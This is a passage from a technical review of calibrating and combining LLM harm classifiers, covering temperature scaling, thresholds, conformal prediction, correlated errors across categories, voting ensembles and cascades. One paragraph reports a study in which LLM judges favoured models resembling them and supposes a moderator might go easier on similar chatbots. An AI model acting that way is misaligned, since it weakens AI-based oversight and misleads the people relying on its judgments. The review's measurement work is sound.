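*Safety-Flag* tested this on about 1,400 texts from seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The models only decided whether to flag each text, so the results don't cover separate harm categories. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The best value of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. A T of 9.0 lowers a stated probability of 99% to 62%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

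Temperature scaling didn't change the decisions, because a probability above 50% stays above 50% at any temperature. Llama still wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts, and OLMo still missed 54% of harmful ones. Scaling also keeps texts in the same order of confidence, so a platform that sends its least certain decisions to human reviewers would still send the same ones.

Changing the prompt or the model had much more effect on false flags. The models answered by choosing between two letters. Replacing the letters with "flag" and "do not flag" cut Llama's false-positive rate from 97% to 33% on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. Across the seven benchmarks, a version of Llama that reasons before it answers flagged 17% of harmless texts, but it missed 21% of harmful ones, while the original missed 8%.

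### Thresholds and rare harms

An operator can reduce over-flagging by setting a separate threshold for each category, using labelled posts to find the lowest one that keeps the false-positive rate below a target. This works well if the model adds roughly the same amount to every post's hate score. Raising a threshold usually means the classifier misses more harmful posts.

A classifier can also flag too little. On six of the *Safety-Flag* benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless ones, so its operator might want a lower threshold.

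The right threshold also depends on how common the harm is. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has 95% precision on a test set where half the posts are harmful, but only 15% on traffic where 1% are.

Calibrated probabilities have the same problem. If a classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, a score of 90% means the odds that a post is harmful are 9 to 1. When only 1% of posts are harmful, those odds are 99 times lower, and the correct probability is about 8%. A temperature or threshold from a balanced benchmark therefore needs adjusting before use on ordinary traffic.

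Operators can measure false positives fairly easily because harmless posts are plentiful, but missed harms are harder to measure. At the 0.17% rate of hate that OpenAI found in its traffic, an operator would have to label about 59,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets thresholds that guarantee a maximum error rate, provided that new posts resemble the labelled ones. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) applied it to toxicity labels on Wikipedia comments. The classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018, with one output for each of seven labels. Six were kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and the seventh was "non-toxic". Örnbratt's master's thesis, *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (2025), describes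 the method more fully.

To set the threshold for threats, Örnbratt took labelled threats that the model hadn't seen in training and recorded how far each one's score fell short of 1. If the operator accepts missing 5% of threats, the threshold is set so that about 95% of these examples get the label, and about 95% of new threats should get it too. In the experiments, the share of comments that received all their correct labels closely followed the chosen level.

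This guarantee limits missed harms but not false flags, so a strict setting can cause over-flagging. When Örnbratt set the accepted error rate at 1%, one version of the classifier gave some comments all seven labels, including both "toxic" and "non-toxic". At higher error rates, some comments got no label at all, and Örnbratt suggests sending these to a person.

An operator more worried about false flags could instead set each threshold using posts that don't contain the harm. The guarantee would then cover each category's false-positive rate.

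Rare harms make the guarantee weaker. Örnbratt allowed for small samples with this formula:

E = ε + √[ln(1/δ) / 2h]

Here ε is the chosen error rate, h is the number of labelled examples, and E is the error rate that the method can guarantee with probability 1 − δ. One version had only 62 threats for calibration. With δ at 0.05, this makes E 15.5 percentage points higher than ε, so choosing an error rate of 5% guarantees only that the rate is at most 20.5%. Reducing the difference to two points would take about 3,750 threats.

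Setting each threshold separately also ignores the links between labels. *Scaling Multi-Label Conformal Prediction with Label Interactions* (Najjar et al., 2025) explains that the usual way to limit errors across all labels is to divide the accepted error rate by the number of labels. An operator with 25 categories who wanted to wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless posts would have to limit each category to 0.2%. If all the wrong flags fell on the same posts, a limit of 5% per category would be enough, so the divided limit would be much stricter than necessary and the classifier would miss more real harms.

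Another option treats each combination of labels as a single answer and returns every combination that seems plausible. This accounts for links between labels, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added category and exceeds 33 million for 25 categories.

### What human-scored essays can fix

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the 12 essay judges described earlier. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above human scores for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 points below for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average gap on a few essays that people had scored, then corrected the judge's other scores by that amount.

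This correction reduced the judges' root-mean-square error from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. Also adjusting the spread of the scores reduced it to 154. The remaining error came from disagreements between judges and people about particular essays, including any mistakes in the human scores. Adding the same number to every score can't resolve those disagreements or change the correlations between scores.

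Calibration can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

Calibration may not last, because model updates can change the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rescoring 20 essays with each new version would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the audit. A moderation team could rescore a fixed set of posts after each update, although a rare harm might need a larger set.

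### What separate adjustments leave behind

Temperature scaling, thresholds and fixed corrections can't change how posts rank within a category. Suppose that, on an unbounded scale, a news report about a racist attack scores 3 for both hate and violence, while a politely worded post that demeans an ethnic group scores 2.5 for hate and 0 for violence. Any hate threshold low enough to flag the demeaning post will also flag the news report.

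A simple model illustrates the effect on joint errors. In the model, a harmless post's hate and violence scores are each the sum of two parts. One part is common to both scores and reflects how nasty the post looks in general, and the other is specific to the category. The three distinct parts are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, so the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 harmless posts.

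| False-positive rate for each category | Wrong flags in each category | Posts with both wrong flags | Posts with both if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 122 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 | 13 | 1 |

Stricter thresholds prevent about 90% of the double flags, which may be enough for a platform. But the remaining double flags are 13 times as common as they would be if errors were independent, up from five times with the original thresholds, because the scores are still just as correlated.

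### Correcting the scores together

A joint correction uses the other scores to estimate the common part and subtract some of it. If the operator of the two-score model wants to know only the part specific to hate, the hate score alone can explain half of the variance in that part, because half of the score's own variance comes from the common part.

Now let the estimate be a times the hate score plus b times the violence score. Its average squared error is (a + b)² + (a − 1)² + b². The three terms come from the common part, the hate part and the violence part. The error is smallest when a is 2/3 and b is −1/3:

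estimated hate part = 2/3 × hate score − 1/3 × violence score

The error is then 1/3, so the estimate explains 2/3 of the variance instead of 1/2. The news report now scores 1.0 and the demeaning post scores 1.7, so a threshold between them correctly flags only the post.

The violence score has no correlation with the part specific to hate, but it helps because it measures what the operator wants to remove. Statisticians call such a score a suppressor variable, and *Control of Halo Error. A Multiple Regression Approach* (1985) proposed treating halo in human ratings the same way.

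More categories make the common part easier to estimate. With K scores built in this way, the best weights are K/(K + 1) for the category's own score and −1/(K + 1) for each of the others. The estimate then explains K/(K + 1) of the variance, or 83% for five categories.

However, the correction can hide posts that contain several harms. Suppose a post has a common part of 0 and specific parts of 2 for both hate and violence. Its corrected hate score is 0.67, while a post with the same hate part and no violence gets 1.33. The corrected hate and violence scores correlate at −0.5 even though the specific parts are independent, so zero correlation between labels is the wrong target for an operator.

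### The risk of subtracting real harm

The two-score model assumes that the common part is entirely error. If it instead reflects hate and violence truly occurring together, a high violence score is no reason to lower the hate score. If the common part were entirely real and the original hate score were perfect, the same correction would leave the score explaining 75% of the real variation in hate, down from 100%.

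Psychologists had this argument about human ratings in the early 1980s. In 1980, Landy and three colleagues proposed removing halo by subtracting from each trait rating the part that the overall rating could predict. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) objected that this treats all the correlation between traits and overall performance as rater error, so it removes some real differences between people, since an employee who is good at most parts of a job should get a high overall rating.

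Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied to this and other criticisms in *Statistical control of halo* by suggesting better ways to estimate how strongly the traits should correlate. That correlation is the right quantity to estimate, but we can't get it from the ratings alone, for the same reason that we can't tell from a classifier's scores how often harms really occur together.

Human labels can supply it for a moderator. Instead of fixing the weights in advance, an operator could fit a regression that predicts the human hate label from all of the classifier's scores. In the two-score model, the best weights depend on how much of the common variance is halo:

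| Share of common variance that is halo | Weight on hate score | Weight on violence score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Half | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

If the scores also contain random error, the best weight on the violence score can even be positive, because a post's violence is then extra evidence that it is hateful.

The regression needs each post to be labeled for every harm it contains. If annotators recorded only one harm per post, hate and violence would never appear together in the labels, and the regression would subtract too much. It would subtract too little if the annotators' own labels contained halo. No published study seems to have tested this kind of correction on harm categories.

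The nearest example is a test of essay strengths and weaknesses by Bannò and colleagues. They put the scores for ten qualities on a common scale and subtracted each essay's average. The results varied widely between qualities. On a combined measure of precision and recall, GPT-4.1 scored 74 at identifying essays with unusually complex language, compared with 42 for a single human rater. It scored only 16 at identifying essays with an unusually low willingness to communicate, compared with 33 for the rater.

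Subtracting the whole average would be risky in moderation, because a post with five equally severe harms would get the same scores as a post with none. Even for essays, much of what the subtraction removed may have been real quality, since the human scores for different qualities were closely correlated.

The common part can also be useful. *Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection*, a study of retail sales staff, found that supervisors' ratings did not correlate with three separate scales from a customer service questionnaire but did correlate with an overall scale combining them. This suggests that the supervisors' general impressions contained real information about performance. A moderator's general impression may likewise be a good guide to whether a post is harmful at all. A platform could therefore use the original scores to decide whether to block a post and the corrected scores to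 decide which team should review it.

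## Do ensembles of models cancel these errors or share them?

Ensembles cancel errors that only one model makes but keep errors that most of the models make. Recent studies, mostly of reasoning questions and answer quality rather than harm labels, found that models share many errors. No published study seems to have measured whether combining models makes wrong flags on different harm categories less correlated.

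An operator can combine answers in four ways: call one model several times and take a vote, let different models vote, give each category to a different model, or have a second model recheck only the cases where the first is unsure (a cascade).

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five models each wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts for hate. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them flag the same post is:

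10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Suppose five models each wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts, and a post is flagged when at least three of them flag it. If the models make mistakes independently, the majority vote wrongly flags about 0.9% of harmless posts. If they always make the same mistakes, it wrongly flags 10%, just as one model would.

Real models fall between these extremes. When an operator averages scores, and the errors of any two models correlate at r, the variance of the average error is:

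variance for one model × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With five models and r at 0.6, the average has 68% of the variance of a single model. With a hundred models, it would still have just over 60%. The effective number of votes, n / [1 + (n − 1)r], is about 1.5 for the five models, so they reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent models would.

An ensemble of inaccurate models can still perform poorly even if the models make different errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama 3.1 8B over-flags and OLMo 2 7B under-flags. If their errors were independent, an ensemble that flagged a text only when both models did would wrongly flag 8.5% of harmless texts and miss 58% of harmful ones, close to the 10% and 54% for OLMo alone.

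### Repeated calls to one model

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same model pushes the result towards the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is right, so it only removes errors the model makes on a minority of calls. If a model flags a harmless post for hate 10% of the time, a majority vote over five calls almost always clears it. If the model flags the post 60% of the time, the vote flags it 68% of the time.

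Sunkavalli's essay audit suggests that averaging repeated calls removes little of the unwanted variance in scores. Excluding real differences between essays and between prompts, about 42% of the variance came from how severe each judge was in general, 36% from judges' reactions to particular essays, and only 19% from differences between repeated calls. Averaging three calls would therefore leave 87% of the unwanted variance, and even with many more calls, about 81% would remain.

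Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's answers more random, and this accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the judge. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit of repeated calls by setting the temperature to zero.

Averaging different judges would reduce the other parts of the variance, but not an error they share. Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays lower than people did, and the average of all 12 would still be 88 points too low on the 1,000-point scale.

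### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

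The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, even with access to the correct answers.

When all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were "contradiction" answers, although this was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items. This resembles over-flagging in that the models shared a tendency to overuse one label, which a vote can't correct.

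More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

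The 33% baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also can't be used for yes-or-no flags, since two models that are both wrong about a flag must have given the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which does work for flags:

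error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two moderators that each label hate correctly on 90% of posts would overlap on 82% of them by chance. If they overlapped on 92%, their error consistency would be 0.56.

Goel and colleagues used their own version of this measure, which also takes the models' probabilities into account, and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. LLM judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. An LLM moderator might therefore be more lenient towards a chatbot that resembles it, though the study tested only judgments of whether answers were correct.

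Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two chatbot responses was better. Three large models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

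Mistakes in the reference labels may explain part of the higher figure. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and two judges each independently misjudge 4% of the items. Each judge would appear wrong on about 7.7% of items, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46, because a wrong label makes both look wrong when they are right. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found that the correlation hardly changed, but their panel consisted of small models, which made so many real errors that a few wrong labels mattered little.

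Their results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, are closer to moderation. The three large models' errors correlated at 0.60, and their majority vote was right on 68.0% of 300 pairs, slightly below their individual average of 71%. A mixed panel of six large and five small models was right on 71.3%, about ten more pairs than the three-model vote. Large and small models shared few errors on the main dataset, so mixing them adds independent votes, but ten pairs is weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

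*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four ensembles of three models on medical questions and found that many of the ensembles' high-risk errors were unanimous. The ensembles also tended to perform like their average member rather than improve on their best one.

### Votes on harm labels

The election benchmark described earlier, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, is one of the few studies to compare single models with ensemble votes on several harm labels. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta labelled posts for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, with all five labels in one prompt. For 1,000 of the posts, the majority vote of three crowd workers served as the reference.

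The table shows agreement with the crowd workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Six single models, range | Six single models, average | Three-model votes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Voting was better than picking a model at random, but not clearly better than picking the best one. Five-model votes agreed slightly less with the workers than three-model votes did. The table leaves out sensationalism and satire because the published single-model figures for those two labels are identical in every row, which is presumably a copying error.

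The models agreed with one another much more than the workers agreed with one another. For hate speech, the average kappa was 0.62 between two models and 0.32 between two workers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models label more consistently, which is true, but shared errors could also produce that consistency. The models' agreement with the workers' majority on hate speech was only 0.28 to 0.46, although some of the difference must come from the workers' mistakes.

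Developers also use votes to create training data. *ExpGuard* used three LLMs from different companies for the labelling mentioned earlier, to reduce shared biases, but any wrong category that two of them agreed on would still have become a training label.

The best evidence in favour of voting comes from models trained for the task. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four parts of a competition on harmful German tweets. The parts covered calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and defamation. Nine fine-tuned models voted on each part, and they differed in base model, training method and the range of labels they had learned.

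The winning panels scored 0.4 to 4.7 points higher on macro-F1 than the team's first, less varied panels of six voters. Steigerwald and colleagues attribute the success to voters that make independent errors, but they measured only how often the voters agreed, not how often they were wrong together. Agreement was lowest on attacks on the democratic order, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 (1 is perfect agreement). Three of the nine voters on that task had trained only on the problematic tweets and could never output "nothing", so they had to disagree with the others on most tweets.

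Adding variety can also increase over-flagging, as it did with these three voters. Nearly all the decisions they changed went from "nothing" to a problematic label. An earlier version with a smaller model in this role applied such labels too often, and its score fell to 64.4, compared with 71.6 for the winner.

### Correlation between models and correlation between labels

All of these studies measured whether different models make the same mistake on one question, whereas correlated over-flagging concerns one model's mistakes on several labels. Either can occur without the other. For example, five models could all wrongly flag one set of posts as hateful and a different set as violent. Voting would then remove none of the errors, even though the errors on the two labels would not cluster.

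The effect of voting on clustered labels depends on why they cluster. Suppose each of five models wrongly flags 1,000 of 10,000 harmless posts for hate and 1,000 for violence, with 600 posts getting both flags, as in the earlier example where phi was 0.56. The table shows the result of taking a separate majority vote on each label.

| | Wrong flags in each category | Posts with both | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
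| One model | 1,000 | 600 | 0.56 |
| Vote, each model misled by different posts | 86 | 23 | 0.26 |
| Vote, all models misled by the same posts | 1,138 | 776 | 0.64 |

In the second row, each model has its own halo, but the models' errors are independent. Voting removes more than 90% of the wrong flags and 96% of the double flags. It leaves 23 double-flagged posts, still far more than the roughly one that independent labels would produce.

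The last row shows a hypothetical case in which 1,667 of the posts look harmful to every model. Each model has a 60% chance of flagging each of these posts for hate and, separately, a 60% chance of flagging it for violence. Voting then increases errors, because most models are usually wrong about these posts. Two models' errors on hate would correlate at 0.56, the same figure Hossain and colleagues found for their three large models.

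Voting can also reduce over-flagging without reducing the correlation. In the earlier example with 200 harmful-looking posts among 1,000 harmless ones, a vote among five such models would cut the wrong flags in each category from 100 to 64, and the posts wrongly flagged in both from about 32 to 20. Phi would rise slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27.

The claim that voting leaves labels correlated when models share a reaction to harmful-looking text is therefore an untested inference. Zhang and colleagues found that all four of their models over-flagged harmful wording, and they attribute this to surface cues. This gives some indirect support for a shared reaction, but their study doesn't show whether the four models wrongly flagged the same texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on intent and instructions were often in the opposite direction from the other models' errors.

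### A different model for each category

An operator could instead assign the hate label to one model and the violence label to another. This prevents the first model's answer on hate, or its general impression of the post, from influencing the violence label. It needs no more calls than scoring each category separately with one model.

If the models make errors independently, the split would reduce the double flags in the example from 600 to 100 and phi to zero. However, each category would still have 1,000 wrong flags, and the number of harmless posts with at least one would rise from 1,400 to 1,900. If the same posts mislead all the models, there would still be 600 double flags. In the experiment with essay raters, giving each trait to different people lowered every correlation but left most of it in place, which suggests that the result for models may fall between these two cases.

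No study seems to have tested whether ensembles of LLMs cancel or share these errors on harm labels. The German competition system comes close because it had a separate ensemble for each kind of harm. But one model trained on all four tasks voted in three of the four winning ensembles, and the team scored each task separately. Three-quarters of the training tweets had labels for at least two tasks, so researchers could use the team's data to check whether errors on different harms fell on the same tweets.

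A split also lets the operator choose the best model for each category. In the election study, GPT-4o agreed most with the crowd workers on hate speech, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did best on speculation. The models would need separate calibration, since a score of 70% from one model may not mean the same as 70% from another.

### Cascades

A cascade sends a case to a second model only when the first model's confidence is below a threshold. It saves money because the first model can be cheap. It also improves accuracy only if the first model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, and the second model is right in those cases.

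Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using the same 5,003 judgments as their comparison of joint and separate calls. The judgments are about answer quality, not harm, and come from nine panels, which are samples from public datasets with human labels. The first stage was one of two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev or Perplexity's Decider. A decision model is a kind of classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The second stage was one of the three low-priced LLMs described earlier.

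The three LLMs usually shared Jev's most confident errors, even though the systems are so different. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels that used graded scales, 84 in all, and looked at the three LLMs' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced 50.3%, based on how often each LLM gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. This baseline is high because it already accounts for tendencies such as scoring too harshly. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

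Some of these errors are debatable, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts rated by several people were on items that divided the raters. The overlap was also smaller on health advice with yes-or-no criteria, which is closer to moderation. There, 44.4% of the LLM verdicts repeated the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

With the low-priced LLMs as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. That figure is optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same data used to test them. In the main comparison, where the thresholds were chosen on separate data, cascades that started with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. Pooling the judges' verdicts didn't significantly beat the most accurate judge either.

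The savings were much larger. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

For over-flagging, the main weakness of a cascade is that the first model's confident errors never reach the second model. If the first model wrongly flags 100 harmless posts for hate and is confident about 50 of them, those 50 flags stay, however good the second model is. An ugly but harmless post that gets confident flags for hate, violence and self-harm keeps all three.

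An operator could send posts with several flags to the second model regardless of confidence. This would target the double flags, although it would also recheck many posts that really contain several harms. The second model's prompt should omit the first model's labels, because GPT-4.1 corrected half as many wrong labels in the anchoring experiment when its prompt included them.
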